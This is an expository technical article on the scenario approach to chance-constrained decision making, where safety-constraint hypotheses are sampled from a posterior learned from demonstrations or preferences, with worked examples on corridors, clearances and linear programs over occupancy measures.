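# The scenario approach with constraint hypotheses sampled from a posterior

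## Uncertain constraints, chance constraints and sampled hypotheses

The scenario approach is a method for choosing a decision when the constraint it must satisfy is uncertain. It draws a finite number of constraints at random from a probability distribution over the candidates, then looks for the best decision that satisfies all of them. Theorems bound the probability that this decision violates a constraint outside the sample. The control theorists Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi introduced the method in the mid-2000s for engineering design, where the unknown is often a physical parameter of the system. The same mathematics applies to an agent, such as a robot, that has to learn its safety rules from people's behaviour and ends up with many candidate rules.

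### Policies, budgets and forbidden states

Researchers usually describe such an agent with a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. The agent chooses its actions with a policy π, where π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. Without constraints, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a discount factor γ below 1 usually gives later rewards less weight.

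Safety enters as a second quantity. In a constrained Markov decision process, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, each state-action pair also carries a cost c(s, a), and the policy has to keep the expected discounted sum of costs within a budget b:

E_π [ Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ b

This is a soft constraint when the budget b is above the lowest attainable cost. The agent may enter a high-cost state if it does so rarely enough to keep the average cost within b. For example, if a collision has cost 1, everything else has cost 0 and b is 0.01, then a policy that collides once per hundred runs is acceptable (ignoring discounting). The constraint is hard when b equals the lowest attainable cost, which is usually zero. If the cost is 1 on a set of forbidden states and 0 elsewhere, a zero budget means that the agent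 must never enter the set. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) write a hard constraint as c(s_t, a_t) ≤ 0 with probability one at every time t.

The averages and probabilities in these definitions are over the agent's trajectories for a given cost function, so they don't account for uncertainty about the cost function itself. For example, a policy can have zero probability of entering a forbidden state under one hypothesis about which states are forbidden, and probability one under another.

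### What demonstrations leave open

One way to learn a constraint is from demonstrations, which are recorded runs by an expert who knows the constraint and obeys it. If the expert took a long route when a shorter one would have earned more reward, something on the shorter route was presumably forbidden, but the detour rarely shows what. Liu and colleagues call the problem ill-posed and illustrate it with a small map on which three forbidden regions all explain the same expert paths. Forbidden cells in the central row account for the expert's extra steps, but those in the top and bottom rows would hardly affect the expert's behaviour, so the paths give almost no information about whether the cells there are forbidden.

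Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, had the same difficulty with a simulated quadrotor carrying a payload of unknown weight. Their unknown constraint had seven parameters, six for the position and size of an obstacle and one for a limit on control effort. A single demonstration showed that a squared control effort of up to 97.85 was safe, but the true limit could be anywhere from there to 100, and the obstacle's extent along one axis was also undetermined. Infinitely many constraints were therefore consistent with the demonstration, as is often the case.

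A constraint hypothesis θ is one complete candidate for the unknown constraint, such as a full map of forbidden states or a full cost function with its budget. Bayes' rule combines a prior distribution over hypotheses with the demonstrations D to give the posterior p(θ | D), the probability of each hypothesis given the demonstrations. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, infer such a posterior for Markov decision processes. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, use the posterior of a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, to choose the start and goal of the next demonstration. Well-chosen demonstrations narrow the posterior, but there is no general reason to expect them to reduce it to a single hypothesis.

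### Acting on a posterior

A small example is enough to compare the options. A robot passing an obstacle must keep a clearance x of at least θ metres, where θ is unknown. After some demonstrations, the robot's posterior for θ is normal with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.3. A larger clearance takes more time, so the objective is to minimise x. The policy has one free parameter, x, and satisfies the hypothesis θ when x ≥ θ.

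The simplest approach is to pick the most likely constraint and treat it as true. Scobee and Sastry (2019) do this in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Under a uniform prior, the most probable constraint is the one that gives the demonstrations the highest likelihood. Even methods that compute a posterior may return only one constraint. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian et al., 2024) describes a Bayesian approach that approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution and then returns the mean constraint. The recent method of Zhang and colleagues also yields one learned cost function.

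For the robot, the most likely value and the mean are both 2.0 m, and a robot that passes at 2.0 m breaks the constraint with posterior probability one half. The width of the posterior does not affect this choice, so the robot would pass at 2.0 m whether the standard deviation were 0.03 m or 0.6 m. The weakness is different on the map with the three forbidden regions. Many methods select the smallest forbidden set that explains the demonstrations, which leaves out the top and bottom rows. This does no harm while the agent keeps to the expert's routes, but a new task may take it through cells that the expert never needed to enter.

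At the other extreme, the agent can insist on satisfying every hypothesis that the data allow, which is called robust optimization. For the robot this has no solution, because a normal distribution has no upper limit, so for any finite clearance some hypothesis requires more. Real posteriors often have bounded support, but a robust solution may still not exist. Chou and colleagues give the example of a robot arm in a cluttered home, where no trajectory is guaranteed safe unless the demonstrations touch each of the many constraints. The region that is safe under all hypotheses can be tiny or split into disconnected pieces. Even when a guaranteed-safe plan exists, it can perform much worse on the planning objective. In a simulated quadrotor maze, such a plan had an objective value of 6.29 (lower is better), compared with an average of 1.28 for their own planner, which balanced the objective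 against the probability of safety and replanned as its sensor revealed obstacles. Some of that gap must be due to the replanning.

*Uncertain convex programs* (Calafiore and Campi, 2005) gives an extreme example of how much a worst-case requirement can worsen the optimal value. The goal is to minimize a number x. With probability one in a million the constraint is x ≥ 1,000,000, and otherwise it is x ≥ 0. Satisfying the constraint in every case requires x to be at least a million, but x can be zero if the tolerated violation probability is above one in a million.

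A third option, between these two, is to accept a small, stated probability of violation. Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958), in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, arrived at this option while working on heating oil scheduling for Standard Oil of New Jersey, where demand depended on the weather. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) recall in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* that the first model was a game against nature, in which the planner prepares for the worst weather an opponent could choose. They did not think "clairvoyant malevolence" was a fair description of weather. The company also had a policy of meeting all demand, but had been unable to do so on several occasions. They therefore wrote the policy as a rule that was to hold almost all the time. *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) set out the approach for planning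 under uncertainty more generally.

For a learned constraint, the central quantity is the violation probability V(π), the posterior probability of the hypotheses that π breaks. A policy breaks a hypothesis if its expected cost under that hypothesis exceeds the budget or, for a hard constraint, if it has any chance of entering a forbidden state. The chance constraint is the requirement

V(π) ≤ ε

where the risk level ε is the largest violation probability that the designer accepts. The agent then minimises its cost among the policies that meet it.

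In the clearance example, V(x) is the probability that θ exceeds x, which is 1 − Φ((x − 2.0)/0.3), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. At ε = 0.05, the smallest acceptable clearance is 2.0 + 1.645 × 0.3, or 2.49 m. The same formula gives the smallest acceptable clearance at other risk levels.

| Requirement | Clearance x | Posterior probability of violation |
|---|---|---|
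| Most likely θ only | 2.00 m | 50% |
| ε = 0.05 | 2.49 m | 5% |
| ε = 0.01 | 2.70 m | 1% |
| ε = 0.001 | 2.93 m | 0.1% |
| ε = 0.000001 | 3.43 m | 0.0001% |
| Every possible θ | no finite value | 0% |

Here, lowering ε from 5% to one in a million requires less than one extra metre, because the tail of a normal distribution thins out so quickly. In the example with the million, the entire increase comes from covering the last small fraction of probability. Which of the two a real problem resembles depends on its posterior and its objective, so no single value of ε suits every application.

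Calafiore and Campi allow the distribution to represent either how often the different cases occur or how much importance the designer attaches to them. A posterior over constraints expresses degrees of belief. The true θ is one fixed number, and if it is 2.6, a robot that passes at 2.49 m breaks the rule on every pass rather than on 5% of passes.

### Why the probability is hard to compute

The one-line answer of 2.49 m depends on having a single linear constraint with a normal distribution. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, remark that this might be the only special case of chance-constrained optimization that is easy to solve. They give two reasons why other cases are difficult.

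Even checking a candidate policy is hard. To find its V, one has to add up the posterior probability of every hypothesis the policy violates. Campi and Calafiore point out in *Decision making in an uncertain environment* that this amounts to a multi-dimensional integral. On a map of only 100 cells, each either safe or forbidden, there are 2^100 hypotheses, about 10^30. Only a few posteriors have enough structure for a shortcut. Chou and colleagues could enforce the chance constraint exactly by assuming a uniform prior and integrating only over box-shaped sets of hypotheses. The resulting plans were safe to the required level but possibly more costly than necessary.

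The other cause is the shape of the set of acceptable decisions. Efficient solvers rely on this set being convex, meaning that every decision on the straight line between two acceptable decisions is also acceptable. A chance constraint can make the set non-convex even when each hypothesis alone gives a convex set. Let x now be the robot's position across a corridor, in metres. With probability 0.04 the rule is x ≤ 1, with probability 0.04 it is x ≥ 2, and otherwise any position is allowed. At ε = 0.05 the robot may drive at 1 or at 2, since each position breaks only one of the two rules. At 1.5 it breaks both, so the violation probability is 0.08, which exceeds ε. In general the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Geng and Xie also cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an objective value within a constant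 factor of the best.

### Sampling the hypotheses

The scenario approach avoids the integral. The designer draws N independent hypotheses θ₁, …, θ_N, called scenarios, from the posterior and solves the scenario program, which minimises the cost while enforcing all N scenarios at once. In the clearance example, the robot must keep a clearance of at least θ₁, at least θ₂ and so on, so the solution is the largest sampled θ. The designer needs a way to sample from the posterior but doesn't need a formula for it.

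Sampling also preserves convexity. If each hypothesis on its own leaves a convex set of decisions, the decisions that satisfy all N form a convex set too, and standard solvers apply. In the corridor, this removes the gap between 1 and 2, but if both of the rare rules appear in the sample, no position satisfies all the sampled rules.

The scenario approach enforces every sampled constraint, even when the designer is willing to accept a 5% violation probability. An alternative, sample average approximation, requires the policy to satisfy 95% of the samples. Choi, Deo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization*, note that this method remains non-convex and often needs integer variables to record which samples the solution may ignore. Enforcing all the samples keeps the computation simple and tends to give a more cautious answer than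 the chance constraint requires. Its main drawback, they note, is that the required number of samples N grows in proportion to 1/ε.

The main question is how likely a solution computed from N sampled constraints is to violate the others. In 2005, Calafiore and Campi answered it for every convex problem with a bound on this probability that depends on the number of samples and of decision variables but not on the distribution. Earlier bounds for linear and certain quadratic problems had used statistical learning theory. Calafiore and Campi instead used the fact that only a few of the sampled constraints determine the solution. In the robot example, only the largest sampled θ determines x, so deleting any of the others leaves x unchanged. *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (Calafiore and Campi, 2006) applied the method to a family of control problems that are hard to solve in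 the worst-case sense.

### Two separate probabilities

The solution is random because the scenarios are random. Suppose that two engineers follow the procedure correctly, each drawing twenty values of θ from the same posterior. One finds a largest value of 2.68 m, for which the violation probability is 1.2%. The other, by chance, finds only 2.41 m, for which the violation probability is 8.6%.

A guarantee for the scenario approach therefore contains two probabilities. The risk level ε concerns the hypotheses, and limits how much of the posterior the chosen policy may violate. The confidence parameter β concerns the luck of the draw, and limits the probability that the sample leads to a policy whose violation probability is above ε. With x_N for the solution computed from N scenarios, the guarantee reads

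P^N { V(x_N) > ε } ≤ β

where P^N is the probability over the draw of all N samples, while V is a probability over a single hypothesis. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) likewise gives the two sources of randomness separate symbols. In the clearance example the solution misses the 5% level only if all N draws fall below the exact answer of 2.49 m, which happens with probability 0.95^N. That is about 36% for twenty draws and 0.6% for a hundred.

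Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, describe the unlucky samples as a "bad set" within the space of all possible samples. All N draws could in principle give the same constraint and reveal almost nothing about the others, so no finite N brings β to zero. But the required sample size depends only logarithmically on β, and Campi and colleagues suggest values such as 10⁻¹⁰, which are small enough to ignore in practice. By contrast, reducing ε tenfold takes roughly ten times as many scenarios.

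## Drawing constraint hypotheses from demonstrations and preferences

The scenario program requires N draws from the posterior p(θ | D). This posterior is proportional to the prior probability of θ times the likelihood p(D | θ), which is the probability that an expert who obeys θ would have produced the demonstrations D. Sampling from it requires a model of how the expert behaves and an algorithm for drawing the samples. Different models of the expert can give quite different posteriors for the same demonstrations.

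### A likelihood for detours

The most common model is a noisily rational expert, who usually picks good runs but not always the best one. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the formula for hard constraints in an environment without randomness. If a trajectory τ with total reward r(τ) obeys θ, its probability is

p(τ | θ) = exp(α r(τ)) / Z(θ)

and otherwise it is zero. The number α sets how reliably the expert prefers higher rewards. At α = 0 all permitted trajectories are equally likely, and at a very large α the expert almost always takes the best one. The normalizing constant Z(θ) is the sum of exp(α r(τ)) over every trajectory that θ permits.

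A hypothesis that forbids more has a smaller Z(θ), so each trajectory it still permits becomes more probable. This increase is large only if the forbidden trajectories had high rewards. Forbidding a remote corner of the map hardly changes Z(θ), so demonstrations contain little information about whether such places are forbidden.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal through a short corridor, which crosses cell A and then cell B, for a reward of −2. The only other route is a detour with a reward of −4. The designer knows that at most one of the two cells is forbidden and gives the three possibilities equal prior probability. The expert takes the detour. With α = 1, the expert would take the detour with probability e⁻⁴ / (e⁻² + e⁻⁴), or 0.119, if neither cell is forbidden. If either cell is forbidden, the detour is the only permitted route and has probability 1.

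| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of a detour | Posterior after one detour | Posterior after three detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cell forbidden | 33.3% | 0.119 | 5.6% | 0.08% |
| Only A forbidden | 33.3% | 1 | 47.2% | 49.96% |
| Only B forbidden | 33.3% | 1 | 47.2% | 49.96% |

More detours would never distinguish A from B, since detours are certain under both hypotheses. The result also depends on α. At α = 0.1 the expert is so erratic that, after three detours, the probability that neither cell is forbidden is still 4.4%, about fifty times its value at α = 1. A designer who overestimates the expert's reliability will get a posterior that is too narrow.

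### A random walk over maps

A map with a hundred cells has too many hypotheses to list, so Papadimitriou and colleagues sample them with Markov chain Monte Carlo. In their method, Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning (BICRL), a hypothesis consists of a "forbidden" or "allowed" label for every state and a penalty for entering forbidden states.

The walk starts from a random hypothesis. At each step the algorithm proposes a small change: it flips the label of one randomly chosen state or adds a normally distributed random number to the penalty. It then computes the likelihood of the demonstrations under the changed hypothesis θ′ and accepts the change with probability

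min { 1, p(D | θ′) p(θ′) / [ p(D | θ) p(θ) ] }

The algorithm always accepts a proposed hypothesis θ′ that improves on the current one, and sometimes accepts one that is worse. If it rejects θ′, it counts the current hypothesis again as the next draw. After enough steps, it visits each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability.

Computing the overall probability of the data, p(D), would require a sum over all hypotheses, but p(D) cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. The constant Z(θ) does not cancel, because it changes with the hypothesis, and it takes the most computation.

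BICRL works with a version of this constant that also suits random environments. In the account of Liu and colleagues, it multiplies the probabilities of the expert's individual actions:

p(D | θ) ∝ Π_t exp( Q_θ(s_t, a_t) − V_θ(s_t) )

Here Q_θ(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and behaving noisily rationally afterwards, with the constraint in force. V_θ(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q_θ(s, a)) over all actions, which makes the action probabilities in each state add up to one. The likelihood is a product over state-action pairs, so the demonstrations can be fragments of runs or even unconnected pairs.

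Flipping one state's label can change the value of every state from which the agent might reach it, so the algorithm has to solve a planning problem for every proposal, including those it rejects. If each planning problem took a second, a walk of 100,000 steps would take almost 28 hours. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which infers rewards instead of constraints, uses Markov chain Monte Carlo even though it takes much more computation than faster approximations, because with enough computation the draws come from the true posterior.

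Small proposals can also slow the walk. In the corridor example, a walk that flips one cell at a time can't go directly from "only A" to "only B". The map with both cells forbidden has prior probability zero, so the walk has to pass through the map with neither forbidden. After three detours, the walk accepts that move about once in 590 proposals. Until then, every draw has the same forbidden cell.

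Papadimitriou and colleagues report that BICRL infers constraints more accurately than earlier methods and leads to safer policies. BICRL starts from an uninformative prior and, according to Liu and colleagues, uses each run's posterior as the prior for the next. This is sound as long as each run uses new demonstrations, since reusing old ones would count the same evidence twice and narrow the posterior without justification. Most of the validation was in discrete state spaces, and Liu and colleagues consider the extension to continuous ones an open problem.

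### Ranking runs instead of replanning

Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, avoid the planning problem by using a different kind of data. A person sorts recorded runs into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. The likelihood is then the probability of these preferences. In the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of pairwise choice, the probability that the person prefers run i to run j is

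exp(α R_i) / [ exp(α R_i) + exp(α R_j) ]

where R_i is the average reward per step of run i under the hypothesis. The denominator has only two terms, whereas Z(θ) runs over every permitted trajectory. To test a new hypothesis, the algorithm only has to score the recorded runs again.

The preference-based method PBICRL describes states by features, such as whether the robot is inside a certain region. A hypothesis gives each feature a penalty weight and a binary indicator, which is 1 if the feature is a constraint. PBICRL adds the penalties of the features marked as constraints to the known task reward. At each step, the algorithm picks a random feature, flips its indicator or perturbs its weight, and accepts or rejects the change according to the likelihood ratio.

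The plain Bradley-Terry model cannot record whether one run is much better than another or only slightly better. Papadimitriou and Brown therefore subtract a margin from the preferred run's score, so that run is the more probable choice only if its original score exceeds the other's by more than the margin. They tune the margins until the gaps between the groups' average rewards roughly match what the expert says about them.

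One test of PBICRL used a point moving across a plane with two penalized regions, with penalties of 10 and 100 per violation. From 60 runs in each of three groups (good, bad and very bad), PBICRL correctly identified which two of the four features were constraints. A version without the binary indicators also assigned penalties to the two harmless features. Without margins, PBICRL underestimated the penalty for the worse region. Its estimates improved considerably once the expert specified that the gap between bad and very bad runs was about four times the gap between good and bad ones.

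They also tested the method on two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, each with an invisible boundary it was not supposed to cross. They compared PBICRL with Inverse Constraint Learning (ICL), which alternates between inferring a constraint and training a policy. The table shows averages over five random seeds.

| Robot and boundary | Squared error, ICL | Squared error, PBICRL | Runtime, ICL | Runtime, PBICRL |
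|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, at 8 | 69.74 | 0.073 | 20,650 s | 3,298 s |
| Ant, at 10 | 103.37 | 0.20 | 22,703 s | 3,165 s |

A squared error of 69.74 means that ICL put the HalfCheetah's boundary more than 8 units away from its true position, close to where the robot starts. PBICRL was six to seven times faster, somewhat less than the order of magnitude that Papadimitriou and Brown claim. PBICRL received 100 good and 100 bad runs with labels, while ICL received 200 good runs, some of which crossed the boundary. Knowing which runs are bad helps a lot in locating a boundary, but someone has to produce the bad runs, which is easier in a simulator than on a real robot.

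PBICRL returns only the most probable hypothesis. Papadimitriou and Brown mention that future work could use the full posterior to obtain policies that meet safety criteria, and the walk already produces the draws a scenario program would need. However, two features of the method would matter for those draws, even though they do little harm to a point estimate.

One problem is that the likelihood overcounts the evidence. Three groups of 60 runs give 10,800 pairs of runs from different groups, and the likelihood multiplies their probabilities as if each pair were a separate judgment. The person made only 180 judgments, one for each run. The resulting posterior is probably much too narrow, so its draws would be more alike than the person's answers justify.

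The published acceptance rule compares only likelihoods, which amounts to a flat prior on the weights. When a feature's indicator is 0, its weight has no effect on the likelihood and can drift without limit. With a flat prior over all real numbers, there is then no proper posterior to sample from. To draw scenarios, a designer would need to add a prior that keeps the weights in a plausible range.

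Later work on preferences questions the assumption that the task reward is known. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) argues that existing methods need either this reward or separate labels for task performance and safety, whereas in practice people's preferences mix several objectives in unknown proportions. If the people who rank the runs dislike jerky motion and the task reward omits it, the sampler may well penalize whatever region the jerky runs crossed. Inferring the reward along with the constraint does not easily solve this because, as Liu and colleagues note, infinitely many combinations of the two can explain the same expert's behavior. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) also learns constraints from human feedback and places itself among recent attempts to do so with Bradley-Terry-type models.

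### Ruling out hypotheses by optimality

Chou and colleagues assume a more exact expert, whose demonstrations are all locally optimal up to a tolerance. This assumption rules out any hypothesis under which a small change to the demonstrated path would improve it without breaking a constraint.

The test uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at a local optimum of a constrained problem (under mild assumptions). Let J(ξ) be the objective that the expert minimizes over paths ξ, and let g(ξ, θ) ≤ 0 express the unknown constraint. Leaving out the known constraints, such as the robot's dynamics, the conditions are

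∇J(ξ) + λ ∇g(ξ, θ) = 0, g(ξ, θ) ≤ 0, λ ≥ 0, λ g(ξ, θ) = 0

The multiplier λ measures how hard the constraint pushes against the path. The last condition makes it zero wherever the path doesn't touch the constraint. Suppose the shortest way to the goal is a straight line, but the expert's path bends at one point. A constraint must be pushing on the path at the bend, so the conditions exclude every hypothesis without an obstacle there. They also exclude every hypothesis with an obstacle that the path would cut through. They don't determine the far side of the obstacle, because the path never touched it.

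Solving these conditions for θ gives one consistent hypothesis, but a belief requires every consistent hypothesis. Chou and colleagues represent the unsafe region as a union of boxes and prove that the set of consistent parameters is also a union of boxes. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the largest box in parameter space throughout which the conditions hold and removes it from the search, until no such box is left. For this representation, it finishes after finitely many boxes, which together cover every consistent parameter.

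To get from this set, F, to a posterior, they assume that the demonstrations are equally likely under every θ in F and impossible under any other. Bayes' rule then has a simple form:

p(θ | D) = p(θ) / P(F) for θ in F, and 0 otherwise

where P(F) is the prior probability of the whole set. The demonstrations remove the inconsistent hypotheses, and the relative probabilities of the remaining ones stay as they were in the prior. In the case of the quadrotor whose control limit lay somewhere between 97.85 and 100, a uniform prior would leave every value in this range equally probable. If the designer doubted that the limit was as high as 100, only the prior could express this.

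When F is a list of boxes that don't overlap and the prior is uniform, sampling is easy because one can pick a box with probability proportional to its volume, then a random point inside it. For less convenient sets, one could draw from the prior and discard whatever fails the conditions, but this can be very inefficient. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* (2024), which infers a system's dynamics from near-optimal runs, tried this and rejected nearly all the draws. It instead used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with reflection, in which a simulated particle moves through the permitted set and bounces off its walls.

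A clumsy demonstration makes the true constraint less probable under the noisily rational model, but under exact optimality a single one can give it probability zero, and no later data can raise it again. Chou and colleagues soften the conditions to allow for approximate optimality, which requires choosing how much suboptimality to tolerate. The noisily rational likelihood of a hypothesis also rises when it forbids attractive alternatives that the expert passed over, whereas Chou and colleagues give all consistent hypotheses the same likelihood, however much they forbid.

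### Rules about order and time

Some safety rules concern the order of events ("put the plate down before the fork") or the whole run ("never touch the glass"), so they can't be drawn as regions on a map. In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018) infer such rules as formulas in linear temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until".

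Each hypothesis in their work is one complete formula that joins three types of clause: conditions that must always hold, subtasks the agent must eventually complete, and orderings among the subtasks. The prior is a short probabilistic program that generates candidate formulas, for example by arranging the subtasks in one or several chains. A random walk like the one in BICRL then samples from the posterior.

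Their likelihood can be computed by checking whether each demonstration satisfies the formula and counting the formula's clauses, without solving a planning problem. If the demonstrations satisfy two formulas equally well, the more demanding one has the higher likelihood, and in one version each additional clause doubles the likelihood. The reasoning is that a run chosen at random would rarely satisfy many clauses. Without such a preference, an empty formula, which every run satisfies, would explain the data as well as any other. In a synthetic domain and in a real table-setting task, the inferred formulas were more than 90% similar to the true ones.

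When demonstrations are few, the preference for demanding formulas can favour superfluous rules. If an expert happens to place the fork before the spoon three times, the posterior will lean towards a rule requiring this order. An agent that follows one superfluous rule is usually safe, but several such rules together can make the task impossible.

### A sample is a whole hypothesis

All these samplers return complete hypotheses, and a scenario has to be one. It may be tempting to store only the probability that each cell is forbidden and to generate maps from these numbers. The corridor shows what goes wrong. After three detours, exactly one of the cells A and B is forbidden, ignoring the remaining 0.08%. Each cell on its own is forbidden with probability one half. A program that tosses a separate coin for each cell gets the following maps:

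| Map | Posterior | Cells drawn separately |
|---|---|---|
| Only A forbidden | 50% | 25% |
| Only B forbidden | 50% | 25% |
| Both forbidden | 0% | 25% |
| Neither forbidden | 0% | 25% |

The posterior rules out half the maps. A robot that drives down the corridor violates the constraint under every hypothesis, so its violation probability is 1, but the separate draws give 0.75.

With hard constraints and a small risk level, this error is usually on the cautious side. The probability that a fixed route crosses a forbidden cell is at most the sum of the individual cells' probabilities, and when these are small, separate draws give nearly that sum. If separate draws give a violation probability of 5%, the true figure is at most about 5.1%, and it may be much lower. For example, if there is a 4% chance that a single obstacle covers two cells on the route, separate draws give 7.8%, and the designer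 rejects a route that meets a 5% limit.

Drawing each cell's cost separately is more dangerous with soft constraints, because the costs average out over the route. Suppose a robot crosses 100 cells of a floor with a total cost budget of 20, ignoring discounting. With probability 10% the whole floor is fragile and every cell costs 1; otherwise every cell costs 0. The true violation probability is therefore 10%. If a program draws each cell separately, about ten cells in each sample are costly, and the total exceeds 20 in only 0.08% of samples. The route would easily pass at ε = 0.05, although its true violation probability is twice that limit.

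Drawing parts of a constraint separately also causes problems for temporal rules. If all six orders of three subtasks are equally probable, each pair is equally likely to go either way. Drawing the three pairs separately gives a circular rule a quarter of the time, such as A before B, B before C and C before A, which no run can satisfy. Posterior means have a related defect. The mean map for the corridor has both cells half forbidden, which matches no map in the posterior. The problem with separate draws arises directly in variational methods that give each state-action pair its own distribution, such as the Beta distributions in Liu et al. (2023).

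For continuous constraints, Qiu and colleagues use the optimality conditions to find the points where a demonstration touches the unknown boundary and to estimate the boundary's slope there. They then fit a Gaussian process to these points and slopes. Earlier work on this approach computed only the posterior mean and covariance, but Qiu and colleagues also sample whole constraint functions. They do this with random Fourier features, which approximate the process by a weighted sum of cosine waves with random frequencies. One draw of the weights fixes the function everywhere, so the values at neighbouring points are consistent with each other.

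The algorithm chooses the next demonstration by finding the point on each sampled function's boundary where the posterior is most uncertain. It then picks a start and a goal so that the expert's path is likely to press against that point. In simulations with a unicycle and a quadcopter and on a real seven-joint arm, demonstrations chosen this way recovered the constraint more accurately than randomly chosen ones.

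The same functions could serve as scenarios, but the designer should check that they do not mark as unsafe any state the expert visited without trouble. A sampled function can do this because the Gaussian process is fitted only to the points where the expert touched the boundary. Zhang and colleagues add that methods based on Gaussian processes scale poorly with the amount of data and require known dynamics. Their neural method avoids both problems but gives no posterior to sample.

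*Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) uses videos of people, a more everyday kind of evidence. It infers risk from the regions people avoid and the small detours they take, and its prior on which pairs of objects are dangerous together comes from a language model. Such a prior could help most where demonstrations provide no information, as with the untouched rows of a map. However, turning a risk field into scenarios would also require knowing how the risks at different points are correlated, for instance whether a laptop that is dangerous to approach from the left is also dangerous to approach from the right.

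## Solving for a policy that satisfies every sampled constraint

Once the designer has N complete hypotheses, they must find the best policy that satisfies all of them. Standard solvers can do this if the acceptable policies form a convex set. Whether they do depends on how the designer describes a policy. Suppose an agent moves left or right, chooses again if it went left, and must never go left and then right. Always going left is safe, and so is always going right. But averaging the action probabilities of these two policies gives a policy that goes left or right with equal probability at each choice, which breaks the rule a quarter of the time. So the safe policies don't form a convex set when described by their action probabilities π(a | s).

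### A linear program over visits

The usual remedy is to describe a policy by how often it visits each state-action pair. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the standard definition of this quantity, the normalized discounted occupancy measure:

ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P_π(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the values add up to one. Averaging two occupancy measures has the same effect as picking one of the two policies at random before the run and following it throughout. In the left-right example, an agent that does this never goes left and then right. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen et al., 2024) proves that any such mixture of safe policies is safe.

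Reward and cost are both linear in ν, since each is a sum of visits times a fixed number. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-Infinitely Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, use this to write planning under many cost constraints as a linear program. If scenario θ_i has cost function c_i and budget b_i, the scenario program is

maximize Σ_{s,a} ν(s, a) r(s, a)

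subject to

Σ_a ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) ν(s′, a′) for every state s

Σ_{s,a} ν(s, a) c_i(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) b_i for i = 1, …, N

ν(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state s and action a

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P is the transition rule. The equations require the agent to visit each state as often as it starts there or arrives from elsewhere. Each sampled hypothesis adds one linear inequality, so the problem remains a linear program however many hypotheses the designer draws. The solution gives the policy π(a | s) = ν(s, a) / Σ_a′ ν(s, a′), which can be assigned any action in states with no visits.

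For tasks with a fixed number of steps H, *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) uses a separate occupancy measure for each step. The program is then H times as large but has the same structure.

### Hard constraints and the union of unsafe sets

Hard constraints make the program simpler. Each sampled hypothesis then has an unsafe set and a budget of zero, so enforcing all N scenarios means staying out of the union of the sampled unsafe sets.

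The designer can delete every state that any sampled constraint forbids, then solve an ordinary planning problem on the remaining states. If transitions are random, the designer must also delete any action that might lead to a deleted state, then any state with no actions left, and repeat until nothing changes. Finding the forbidden states takes time proportional to the number of samples, N, but the planning problem doesn't grow with N.

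The union is usually a hypothesis with zero posterior probability. In the corridor with cells A and B, only one cell is forbidden under each hypothesis, but a sample of ten almost certainly contains both maps, so the program forbids both cells. Suppose instead that exactly one cell on a map of 100 is forbidden, with each cell equally likely. A route through five cells has a violation probability of only 5%, but 50 draws rule out about 39 cells and 300 draws rule out about 95. The few cells left after 300 draws will rarely connect the start to the goal, so the scenario program will usually be infeasible.

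### A shortcut with an uncertain cost

With soft constraints the agent can use a risky option some of the time. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut that pays 10 or a detour that pays 6. The detour has no cost, the budget is 0.3, and three sampled hypotheses put the shortcut's cost at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability p, its expected reward is 6 + 4p (ignoring discounting). The three scenarios require

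0.2p ≤ 0.3, 0.5p ≤ 0.3, 0.8p ≤ 0.3

The last of these is the tightest and gives p = 0.375. A single constraint on the average cost, 0.5, would instead allow p = 0.6.

| Constraint enforced | Use of shortcut | Value | Expected cost if the shortcut costs 0.2 | … if it costs 0.5 | … if it costs 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three hypotheses | 37.5% | 7.5 | 0.075 | 0.1875 | 0.30 |
| Average cost only | 60% | 8.4 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
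| Only the 0.2 hypothesis | 100% | 10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

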